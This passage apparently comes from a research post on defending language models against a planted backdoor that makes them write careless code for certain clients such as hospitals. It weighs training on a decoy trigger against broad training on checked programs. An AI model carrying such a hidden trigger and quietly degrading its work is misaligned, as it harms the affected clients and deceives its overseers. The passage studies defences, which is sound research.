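A developer worried about careless code could try the same thing by planting a made-up trigger for careless programs, then training the model to write careful programs when that trigger appears. The developer would need to know the payload but not the affected clients, an advantage over every method that starts with a list of contexts. It might not work, because careless code may change the model's activations too little for the two backdoors to have much in common.

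A simpler option is to train the model on carefully checked programs for as many kinds of client as possible. If these include hospitals, the training could reduce the gap whatever its cause. It would also make it harder to find out later whether anyone had planted the gap, so the developer should keep a copy of the original model. With either method, the developer would have to test the affected context to confirm that the gap had closed, and would still have to guess which context that was.
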